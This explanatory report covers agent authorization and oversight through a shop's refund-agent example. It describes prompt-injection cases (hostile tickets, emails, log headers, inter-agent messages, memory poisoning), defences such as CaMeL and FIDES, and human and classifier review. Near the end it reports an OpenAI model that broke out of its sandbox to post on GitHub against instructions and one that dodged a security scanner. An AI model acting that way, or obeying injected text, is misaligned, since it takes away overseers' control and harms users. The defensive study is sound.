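Reading data has the same problem. Looking up one order per ticket is harmless, but at 200 tickets a day the agent sees 73,000 orders a year. If it keeps notes between tickets, those notes could become a customer list that nobody authorized it to compile.

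Surapani and colleagues name limiting what an agent's actions add up to as one of the two main unsolved problems in agent authorization, along with enforcement while the agent runs. Money is easy to limit because the harness can add it up, but it is much harder to choose a unit for disclosed data or deleted files. Parkinson and colleagues mention one attempt, the Irreversibility Budget, which deducts for each action the loss that would remain after any attempt to undo it.

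Permissions can also combine across agents. Suppose one of the shop's agents can mark an order as returned but can't issue refunds, and another automatically refunds any order marked as returned. The first agent can then cause refunds, although someone reviewing its permissions would find nothing about money.

Parisel proposes a way to find such combinations before a company turns the agents on. The company maps its agents, drawing an arrow from one to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. It sets a threshold for how sensitive the connected resources must be, and how far apart in the organisation, before an arrow appears. It then looks for paths that join authority it meant to keep apart. The method is a theory with a worked example, and the map shows only what could happen. If most agents can message each other, the map might contain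 so many arrows that nobody reviews them all.

### Elastic permissions

With fixed limits, the shop must choose between an agent that can do too much and one that keeps stopping to ask for permission. People soon tire of being asked. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of its coding agent's permission requests.

Elastic least privilege is a proposed compromise. The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can temporarily acquire more, up to a limit its owner sets. Each extra permission uses part of a budget that refills over time. The amount depends on what the permission allows, so reading might use 1 unit, writing 3 and administering a system 9. When the agent finishes, or its time or budget runs out, it returns to the baseline.

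Unlike most earlier systems, this one shows the model the prices while it plans. If the model can answer a customer either by reading one order or by exporting the whole database, the prices show that the export costs more. The model can also give up a permission it no longer needs.

An agent can't buy some combinations of abilities. One rule prevents it from having all three of these in the same session: reading untrusted text, accessing sensitive data and changing anything outside itself. An agent with one of these abilities pays 1.5 times the normal price for more authority, and an agent with two pays triple and can't buy the third. Giving up the ability to read untrusted text doesn't help, because what the agent has already read remains in the model's context.

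This rule would stop the shop's agent from doing its job. The agent reads strangers' tickets, looks up private orders and pays refunds, so it needs all three abilities. The shop would have to relax the rule or have a person pay the refunds.

The case for elastic permissions is strongest for general assistants, whose next task nobody can predict. But the proposal includes no experiments, and its proposers call its effectiveness an open question. The agents that Yang and colleagues tested often ignored how broad a tool was when they hit an error, and a model may ignore a price then too. The budget would still limit what the model can acquire, because a separate program enforces it.

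The outer limit needs as much care as a fixed role, since an agent under an attacker's influence can request anything inside it until the budget runs out. The baseline can also grow, because when an agent keeps requesting the same permission, the system suggests that the owner make it permanent. An attacker who can produce steady, plausible requests might get a permission added to the baseline this way.

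### A thief with a narrow credential

A limit restricts a thief only if it applies to the credential he steals. The shop's refund policy runs in the harness, so a thief can bypass it by sending a copied payment key straight to the provider. He can still take up to $270,000, even though the agent can now lose only $800 a day.

The shop has two ways to extend the policy to him. If the provider lets customers limit a key, the shop can set the $100 limit and the $800 total there. The provider can't check that a refund matches a ticket, because it doesn't know about tickets, but the total keeps the loss small.

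Otherwise, the shop can move the payment key to a small refund service on a separate server. The harness then gets a credential that works only with that service, and the service checks every rule before it pays. A thief who breaks into the harness's server can still get refunds, but only ones the policy allows. To get the payment key, he also has to break into the refund service, which runs much less code than the agent and never reads ticket text.

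The order system needs the same treatment, because a thief could use the key file on the harness's server to get tokens for every order.

Crane's token would have been as useful to a thief as it was to the agent. If the token had allowed only domain changes, neither could have used it to delete the database. A thief could still have taken the rental companies' booking system offline by removing its domains, because Crane created the token for changing domains.

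## Text from outsiders that steers an agent

A narrow token limits what its holder can do, but other people can still influence how the holder uses it, a problem that predates language models. The shop's agent reads messages from strangers, and those messages can influence which of its permitted calls it makes.

### The compiler and the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in a system directory called SYSX, so Tymshare's staff gave it permission to write to files in that directory.

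The same directory contained the billing records, in a file called BILL. One customer learned the name and gave it as the destination for his debugging output. The compiler had permission to write in SYSX, so the operating system let it overwrite the file.

The customer never had permission to change BILL. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It used the customer's authority for debugging output and its own for statistics, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which one applied to a particular file. Checking file names inside the compiler wouldn't have solved this, because customers had good reasons to name files in other directories, some people could legitimately write to SYSX, and a list of forbidden names would go out of date whenever someone added a sensitive file.

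### A ticket about someone else's order

Suppose a past customer of the shop is trying to find a woman who has an order there. He writes about her order, "Order 4471 hasn't arrived. Which address is it going to?" The agent looks it up and replies with her address.

The order number corresponds to the file name, and the agent's service account, which can read any order, corresponds to the compiler's permission over SYSX. Every permission check passes, and nobody has stolen a credential. The man didn't need to phrase his message as a command to the agent.

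An access list records who may use each object. The list for order 4471 rightly includes the agent, because the woman may write in about her order tomorrow. But an ordinary list can't let the agent read the order while answering her tickets and block it while answering his.

Tymshare tried to fill a similar gap with a new system call that let a program state which of its two authorities it was using. Some applications soon needed more than two, and the shop's agent would need a separate one for every customer who writes in. The rules for opening a file had also become hard to follow. When Hardy last wrote them down, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

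### Capabilities

Hardy's solution is a capability, a reference that identifies an object and authorizes its holder to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability to his own output file instead of a file name, and the compiler would have a separate capability to the statistics file. The customer couldn't direct output to BILL, because he would have no capability to that file. Hardy reports that capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones built on access lists, but he wasn't a neutral judge, because he worked for Key Logic, whose operating system KeyKOS used capabilities throughout.

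The shop could do something similar for each ticket. The helpdesk records which account sent the message. A program outside the model could exchange that account's identity for a short-lived token that grants read access only to that customer's orders, and the harness would use it for every look-up on the ticket. The man could still type 4471, but the order system would refuse the request.

The shop's refund policy already compares the customer on the ticket with the customer on the order. The shop could copy that rule into the look-up tool, but it would have to add it to every later tool as well. If each ticket has its own token, the order system applies the limit whichever tool makes the request.

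### Instructions and data in one stream

Hardy's compiler was a fixed program, so its programmers knew which part of the code wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, and they could attach the right capability to each. A model has no such parts. It receives the owner's instructions and the stranger's text together, and either may affect any call.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise her recent emails about a project and send the summary to her manager. One email contains instructions to send a private message to an outsider instead. The agent needs to read her mailbox and send mail to do its task, so the user was right to allow both. Separating her authority from other people's doesn't help here, because the stranger supplies only the instruction and the agent carries it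 out with her authority.

A capability to send mail only to the manager would stop this attack, but that limit has to be inferred from the user's request, which is difficult for the permission systems in the previous section when the request is vague. Capabilities reduce what a stranger can reach through an agent, but he can still choose among the actions that remain.

Prompt injection therefore misuses valid authority. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may allow access without establishing which actions are authorized. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan of the security company Ox Security says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* that "the agent already has the permissions it needs." His company found prompt injection or tool poisoning, which hides instructions in a tool the agent uses, in 22% of the MCP servers it had flagged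 as suspicious.

### CaMeL

One defence is to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the tool calls. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between a privileged model, which reads the user's request and decides which tools to call, and a quarantined model, which reads the untrusted text but has no tools.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, turns this idea into a working system. The privileged model writes a short program before it has seen any untrusted text. For the toaster buyer's ticket, the program might be:

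```
ticket = get_ticket(9120)
number = quarantined("Which order is this about?", ticket.text)
order  = get_order(number)
answer = quarantined("Answer the question", ticket.text, order)
post_reply(ticket=9120, text=answer)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. If the ticket contains a demand to refund every order placed in March, the interpreter issues no refunds, because the program has no line that does so. The demand may mislead the quarantined model, but that model can't call tools.

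The ticket still controls `number`. If the man writes 4471, the program runs as planned and posts the woman's address. To deal with this, CaMeL's second part attaches a record to every value of where it came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. These records are called capabilities, but they are labels, not keys in Hardy's sense. The label on `order` lists the woman as a permitted reader, and `answer` inherits the restriction because it was made from `order`. Before posting the reply, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that returns "allow" or "deny". The policy denies the call because the man isn't a permitted reader. The shop has to write that policy and label its orders correctly.

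The usual test for such defences is AgentDojo, which simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. It has 97 ordinary tasks and places an attacker's instructions in the data that tools return. Researchers count how often the agent completes the user's task and how often it carries out the attacker's. CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025).

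CaMeL reduced task completion more in later tests. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted AgentDojo so that several agents share each task, and tested each of five models on 949 tasks under attack. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

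Most of the lost tasks failed because the model had to finish its plan before seeing any data. If a ticket turned out to concern two orders, the program above would fetch only one, whereas an ordinary agent could notice the second order and fetch it too.

The researchers also tested CaMeL without any policies, leaving only the separation of planning from reading. In that configuration, the man asking about order 4471 would have received the address.

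### Text that passes between agents

The remaining 0.2% of attacks all exploited the point where one agent gives work to another. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, someone had planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. A coordinating agent fetched the applicants' details through a database agent and told a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The coordinator treated the planted instruction as data, but its message to the notification agent included the summary, which contained that instruction. The notification agent treated the whole message as instructions from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

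The same thing could happen if the shop's refund agent wrote "pay this customer, who says:" and pasted in the ticket. The fix is to send instructions and data in separate fields and have an interpreter reject any instruction that contains a tool's output. With this change, none of the attacks succeeded, but performance on the maintenance tasks fell by another 3.2 points, or 0.85 for the two strongest models. The researchers have shown that the fix works when agents form a simple hierarchy, but not when they write to shared memory or message each other freely.

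### FIDES

CaMeL's agents lose tasks because they plan too early. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model choose each call after seeing the previous result, but hides the untrusted parts of that result. It could handle the cracked kettle like this:

1. The helpdesk tool returns the ticket. It labels the account number as trusted, because the customer signed in, and the message as untrusted.
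2. FIDES stores the message in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
3. The planning model has a separate model, which has no tools, read the message and answer yes or no: does the customer want a refund for a damaged item?
4. The planning model reads the answer and requests the refund.
5. A policy engine checks the labels on the request and allows or refuses it.

Labels combine by fixed rules. Anything made from trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. Anything made from two private documents is readable only by people who may read both, so a summary might have this label:

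```
readers = {Dana, manager} ∩ {Dana, warehouse} = {Dana}
```

One policy allows an important call only if trusted data led to it. Another allows the agent to send information only to people permitted to read it. The yes-or-no answer in step 3 is untrusted, but the shop can make an exception for it because one bit is too small to contain an attacker's instructions. That bit still decides whether the customer gets $38, but she can't talk the agent into refunding anyone else.

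Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with one type of attack and GPT-4o, an older model. By their count, an ordinary agent carried out 152 injected instructions with the policies switched off. With the policies switched on, neither FIDES nor the ordinary agent carried out any, but they differed in how many tasks they completed when nobody was attacking.

| AgentDojo setting | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
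|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed 50% of tasks, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. Some banking tasks failed because they required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies forbid. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o confused the variables. Using OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, raised the travel score from 41% to 68%, so the gap between FIDES and the unprotected agent would probably be smaller with current models.

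The result of zero successful attacks is less impressive than it looks because the researchers knew in advance where the attacks would appear. They labelled a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. The shop would have to find every field a stranger can write in, and one missed field could let an attack through.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) needs no labels. It holds that within one session an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

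- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes something or communicates with the outside world.

The proposal for elastic permissions forbids the same combination. If a task needs all three properties, Meta wants human approval of the agent's actions or another reliable check. An agent can also swap one property for another partway through a task. For example, it might research a topic on the web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

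The shop's agent needs all three. To follow Meta's rule, the shop could let it read tickets and orders but only draft replies and refunds for Dana to approve. She would then have to check 200 drafts a day.

Meta supports the rule with worked examples but no measurements, so it is unknown how the rule compares with CaMeL or FIDES. Meta warns that a person may approve a harmful action without reading it, and that the rule doesn't address an agent's own mistakes.

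The rule also assumes that a new session starts clean, which may not be true of an agent that keeps notes. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants a false fact or instruction in those notes. David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that the agent may act on it weeks later, in a conversation that doesn't involve the attacker. A separate token for each ticket wouldn't remove a false note about the refund policy. Kasabji adds that researchers, not attackers, have done most of the memory poisoning so far.

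### How often current models follow injected text

Developers also train models to ignore instructions in untrusted text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports the largest public measurement, a competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to steer 13 models. Every model sometimes failed, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so an attacker can sometimes reuse a strategy against a different agent.

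The security company Gray Swan runs this type of competition with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several AI developers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records that they repeated it through August 2026. The scenarios include leaked private data, deleted data and unwanted payments.

The figures below also include results from the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, Opus 4.6 results that VentureBeat took from Anthropic's report on the model, and Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 results from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

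| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Public competition, each attempt | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Public competition, each attempt | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface with safeguards, within 200 attempts | 57.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Multi-agent AgentDojo, no CaMeL | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Multi-agent AgentDojo, no CaMeL | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's test, within 15 attempts | 5.5% |
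| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's software | 0% |

Only rows from the same test are comparable. For example, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but attacks through a graphical interface often succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar gap for GPT-5.6, which resisted attacks typed directly into a chat better than those that arrived through tools, as the shop's tickets do.

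Recording zero successful attacks in a test doesn't show that an agent is immune. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's score may reflect the particular attacks tested, and that in large competitions, attackers who adapt have succeeded against every leading model. Even if the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true attack success rate of about 2% could produce no successes.

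An attacker can also improve the odds by trying repeatedly. If every batch of 15 tickets had a separate 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5, a stranger who sent 300 tickets would have a 33% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance may be lower, because attempts aren't independent. Without safeguards, a single attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time. At that rate, 200 independent attempts would almost always include a success, but the measured figure was 78.6%, evidently because attacks fail in some scenarios however often the attacker tries.

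When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it wrote that even a 1% success rate for these attacks is a meaningful risk. More training doesn't always reduce that risk. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on a larger collection of attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection may contain the same attack many times.

### An agent that stopped recording an attack

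In Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, Adrien Merveille of the security company Check Point describes an attack on a working system. A company used AI agents to search its security logs for signs of attack. Some web request headers accept free text, which the logs kept. Attackers used a header to tell the agent to stop logging traffic from one network address for ten minutes. The agent did so, and the attack went unnoticed. The attackers then sent a final message telling the agent to resume its normal work.

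Merveille doesn't name the company, and Check Point sells security products, so the account needs independent confirmation. It still shows how hard the labelling in FIDES would be in practice, because outsiders write part of what people think of as the company's own log. The attackers needed no account or credential to send a web request. The damage also depended on the agent having permission to switch off logging, which it didn't need for searching logs.

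### New keys and narrow permissions

Replacing the agent's keys wouldn't have helped that company. The harness would have loaded the new key, and the next header could have steered the agent again. Shorter expiry times don't help because the harness keeps obtaining fresh tokens. Sender-constrained tokens don't help either, because the caller is the rightful holder. These measures help only if the stranger persuades the agent to reveal a key and then uses it himself.

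Narrow permissions help. If the agent gets a separate token for each support ticket, limited to that ticket's data, a customer writing about his toaster can't use the agent to get another customer's address. He can still lie to it about the toaster.

The agent's replies are harder to limit. Suppose a customer receives an email saying that her kettle is being recalled and that she must enter her card number on a website to get a refund. She pastes the email into a ticket and asks whether it is genuine. The email includes text written to steer the shop's agent, and the agent replies that the recall is real. It has stayed within its permissions, because it has read only her ticket and written only to her.

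## Reviewing an agent's calls

The customer who pasted the recall email got a false answer from an agent that had stayed within its permissions. To catch such a case, the shop has to judge whether the agent's call fits the task. It can use a fixed rule, a person or a second model to do this, and a policy enforcement point makes the agent wait for the decision.

### The policy enforcement point

When the shop's model requests the $38 refund, the harness sends the request to the enforcement point before it attaches the payment key. Surapani and colleagues describe a call by seven properties, which for the cracked kettle might be:

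```
principals:  Dana, then refund-agent
operation:   issue_refund
target:      order 4417
arguments:   amount = 38.00
scope:       refunds of up to $100
context:     ticket 9107, 10:04 a.m., no earlier refund
provenance:  price from the order system,
             report of damage from the customer
```

The enforcement point compares this record with the shop's policy. It can use rules about the call's arguments to determine whether the order belongs to the customer and whether $38 is within the limit. It then allows the call, refuses it with a reason the model can act on, or holds it for review.

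Sometimes the evidence is incomplete, for example because the order system is down and nothing can confirm the price. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that reports such cases as unknown instead of treating them as safe. In its strict setting, the monitor blocks them.

The enforcement point has to sit outside the model because a ticket that causes the model to make a bad call can also cause it to approve that call. The enforcement point also has to be the agent's only route to the payment key, and it must send the same request it checked. If the amount changes from $38 to $380 after Dana approves the refund, her approval shouldn't count. Hossain and colleagues' design ties each approval to the exact arguments the person saw.

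Fixed rules can't determine whether a rambling complaint is a request for a refund, or whether a reply about a recall is true. The enforcement point needs a person or another model to judge those questions.

### When to ask a person

Asking a person to approve a call makes most sense when the call is hard to undo, costs a lot or affects someone outside the organisation. Looking up an order meets none of these conditions. A refund costs money that the shop may not get back, and a reply goes to a stranger who can keep a copy.

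Products already sort calls this way. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's browser agent Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires a person to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can also let a person change a call's arguments before it runs. That would suit Dana, who may want to correct a refund's amount more often than refuse the refund.

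How many calls a guard sends for review matters as much as which ones it sends. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. By the three-hundredth routine request, the second reviewer is tired and used to clicking "approve", so the second guard may provide less protection than the first.

### How carefully people review

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do object when a question seems worth reading.

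Anthropic also tested people's attention directly. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused only 13.6% of these commands. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were working in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own code.

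Better approval prompts help people review an agent's calls. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each use one of four displays to approve or deny 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
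| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. The volunteers probably did better than Anthropic's testers because they had nothing to do except review, and half the requests they saw were bad. If Dana checked 200 drafts a day at the speeds in the table, she would need 54 minutes with the short descriptions and nearly two hours with the best display.

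*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of these, and prompts that showed a command but not its effects were a factor in 31.

People could write their own rules in advance and review only the actions those rules don't cover. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who did this approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that reached them, compared with 40.3% for participants who wrote no rules and decided as the agent worked. The two groups saw different mixes of actions, so the gap may not mean that writing rules made people careless. Among the first 94 participants, though, the self-written policies also blocked 25 percentage points less overreach overall.

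### Delays, drafts and undo

The shop can ask Dana fewer questions if it makes mistakes cheaper.

| Measure | Example | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | A reply stays unsent until Dana sends it | A bad reply she sends without reading |
| Delay | The harness holds the night's refunds until noon | A bad refund nobody notices by noon |
| Soft deletion | Railway keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours | A deletion nobody notices for two days |
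| Spending limit | The harness stops refunds at $800 a day | The first $800 |

Delaying an agent's call only helps if someone reviews it before the delay ends. A refund requested at 3 a.m. with a two-hour delay goes through before a reviewer who starts work at nine can see it. Holding the night's refunds until noon lets the reviewer read them as one list. Sixty refunds to customers who never complained would stand out in that list, although each might have looked ordinary in its own approval prompt.

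*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action can be undone. A developer could then focus on the few that can't be undone. For example, no delay or backup helps once the agent has sent a customer's address to the wrong person.

### Anthropic's auto mode

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 to replace most of Claude Code's prompts with a second model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers:

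1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run immediately. So do commands the user has specifically allowed, unless the rule is so broad that it would permit almost any code.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, because the developer can inspect and reverse them with version control.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and calls to outside services, goes to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each call.

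The classifier first gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the call, it examines the same material again and reasons through it before deciding.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve a call, and text planted in a web page doesn't reach it. But the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job the user never named, for example, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

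The classifier should mainly check whether the user authorised the particular action. A request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise deleting shared branches. The classifier should also block an agent that gets a login error and then searches the computer for other tokens, as Crane's agent did before it deleted his database.

When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

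Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of calls, counting dangerous calls it allowed as misses and harmless calls it blocked as false alarms.

| Test set | Calls | Measure | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' real calls | 10,000 | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real calls that went too far | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

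The second stage removes most false alarms but lets through more dangerous calls. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant one for an agent's own overreach, but it reflects only about nine misses in 52 calls. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested auto mode independently and found that it missed 81.0% of dangerous actions. The tasks were written to make the user's aim clear but leave the target or the acceptable risk unclear, so this result doesn't contradict Anthropic's. More than a third of the actions were file edits inside the project, which the classifier never checks. Among the 160 actions it did check, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. The shop's results will probably be closer to these if its instructions to the agent are vague.

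Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscriptions in August 2026. In the experiment with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic calls. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

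### OpenAI's auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, mostly works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and normally has no network access. It must ask permission before doing anything outside the sandbox. In April 2026 OpenAI released auto-review, in which a second agent answers these requests.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that receives the proposed action and a shortened record of the session. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, it sees some of the agent's messages and tool results, and it can make read-only checks. This gives it more evidence about where a detail came from, but also exposes it to more text written by strangers. After a refusal, a user can approve one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer checks the retry too.

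*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the workload with 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

OpenAI tested the reviewer mostly on synthetic cases. The reviewer caught 90.3% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted and 99.3% of those prompted by injected text. The 99.3% figure covers three kinds of attack, and it falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and altered data are included. OpenAI says many of the extra misses weren't serious. The reviewer also approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved.

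Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tested both products on 72 injection scenarios, running each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% succeeded when Codex had full access and 5.83% with auto-review, so the reviewer stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The test is weaker evidence about auto mode, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. Willison wrote that he would like more independent confirmation. OpenAI had released a newer version of auto-review by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

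### Errors in 10,000 calls

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, of which 20 go beyond what its user authorised. For auto mode, Anthropic's rates give:

```
missed:           20 × 17%     = 3.4
wrongly blocked:  9,980 × 0.4% = 40
```

If an agent asks to run 720 calls outside the sandbox, as in OpenAI's illustration, and all 20 bad calls are among them, auto-review misses 9.7% of the bad calls and wrongly blocks 0.9% of the other 700.

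| Reviewer | Who measured the rates | Bad calls missed, of 20 | Good calls blocked, of 9,980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, real calls | Anthropic | 3.4 | 40 |
| Auto mode, ambiguous tasks | Ji and colleagues | 16.2 | Not comparable |
| Auto-review, synthetic overreach | OpenAI | 1.9 | 6 |
| Paid testers reading prompts | Anthropic's research vendor | 17.3 | Not measured |

The table can't show which product is better, because each row comes from a different test. Auto-review's low number of wrongful blocks also depends on the sandbox, which lets 9,280 calls run without review. If some of the 20 bad calls do their damage inside the sandbox, the reviewer never receives them.

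In this example, auto mode blocks 40 good calls and about 17 bad ones, so most of its blocks are mistakes. If only two calls in 10,000 were bad, about one block in 25 would be correct. A coding agent that is wrongly blocked usually has to retry just once, because there is often another way to do the job. The shop's agent has only one way to pay a refund, so the customer would have to wait for Dana.

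### Running a command before approving it

A reviewer that reads only a command can miss what the command does. For example, `make clean` normally deletes files that a program can rebuild, but a file called a Makefile determines which files it deletes, and these might include the developer's source code.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that runs an agent's command before a model reviews it. Caper saves a snapshot of the workspace, runs the command with the network off, and gives the reviewing model a short report of which files changed and what the command tried to contact. If the reviewer approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

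The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command but a safe tool. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks under auto mode and in 6.9% when Caper replaced auto mode's classifier inside Claude Code. In its own harness, Caper allowed harm in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of the harmless twins. When the reviewer had to predict a command's effects instead of observing them, it prevented slightly more harm but blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. All the auto mode runs used models from other companies, so the results reflect Anthropic's design more than the product its customers use.

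This works for files on one machine. The shop can't try out a refund this way, because the payment provider would actually pay it. Wu and colleagues also compared Caper with YoloFS, which shows the agent what it changed after each command and lets it undo the changes. On a second benchmark, YoloFS resulted in slightly more harm than having no approval, because an agent can't take back a password it has already sent.

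### Reviewing a whole sequence

Some calls are harmful only because of what came before them. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Injected text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The tool and recipient are permitted and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only that request has no reason to refuse it.

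The monitor tracks what went into each file, much as FIDES labels data, so it can warn that the agent made the attachment from the raw invoices. In tests, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and blocking the actions it warned about cut one agent's rate of harmful outcomes from 43.3% to 5.0%.

The shop could face a slower version, in which a customer opens nine tickets over nine months, each reporting a different kettle that arrived cracked, and the agent refunds all nine. Every refund follows the shop's rules. A reviewer that sees only the current ticket would find nothing wrong, but one that also sees the customer's history might ask for a photograph.

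Long tasks create more of these sequences. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal model that can work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had told it to post its benchmark results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to post them on GitHub. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub.

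In another task, the same model tried to recover other systems' private solutions. When a security scanner blocked it, the model got around the block through steps that each looked acceptable alone. It wrote in its comments to the user that it was avoiding the scanner. A reviewer with the full record would have seen those comments, but one that receives only the user's messages and the tool calls, like Anthropic's classifier, would not.

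OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence as it develops. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can resume the work after a false alarm. OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be minor. This test is weaker evidence than the figures for single calls, because OpenAI published no miss rate or false-alarm rate and the model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour.

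### Shared blind spots

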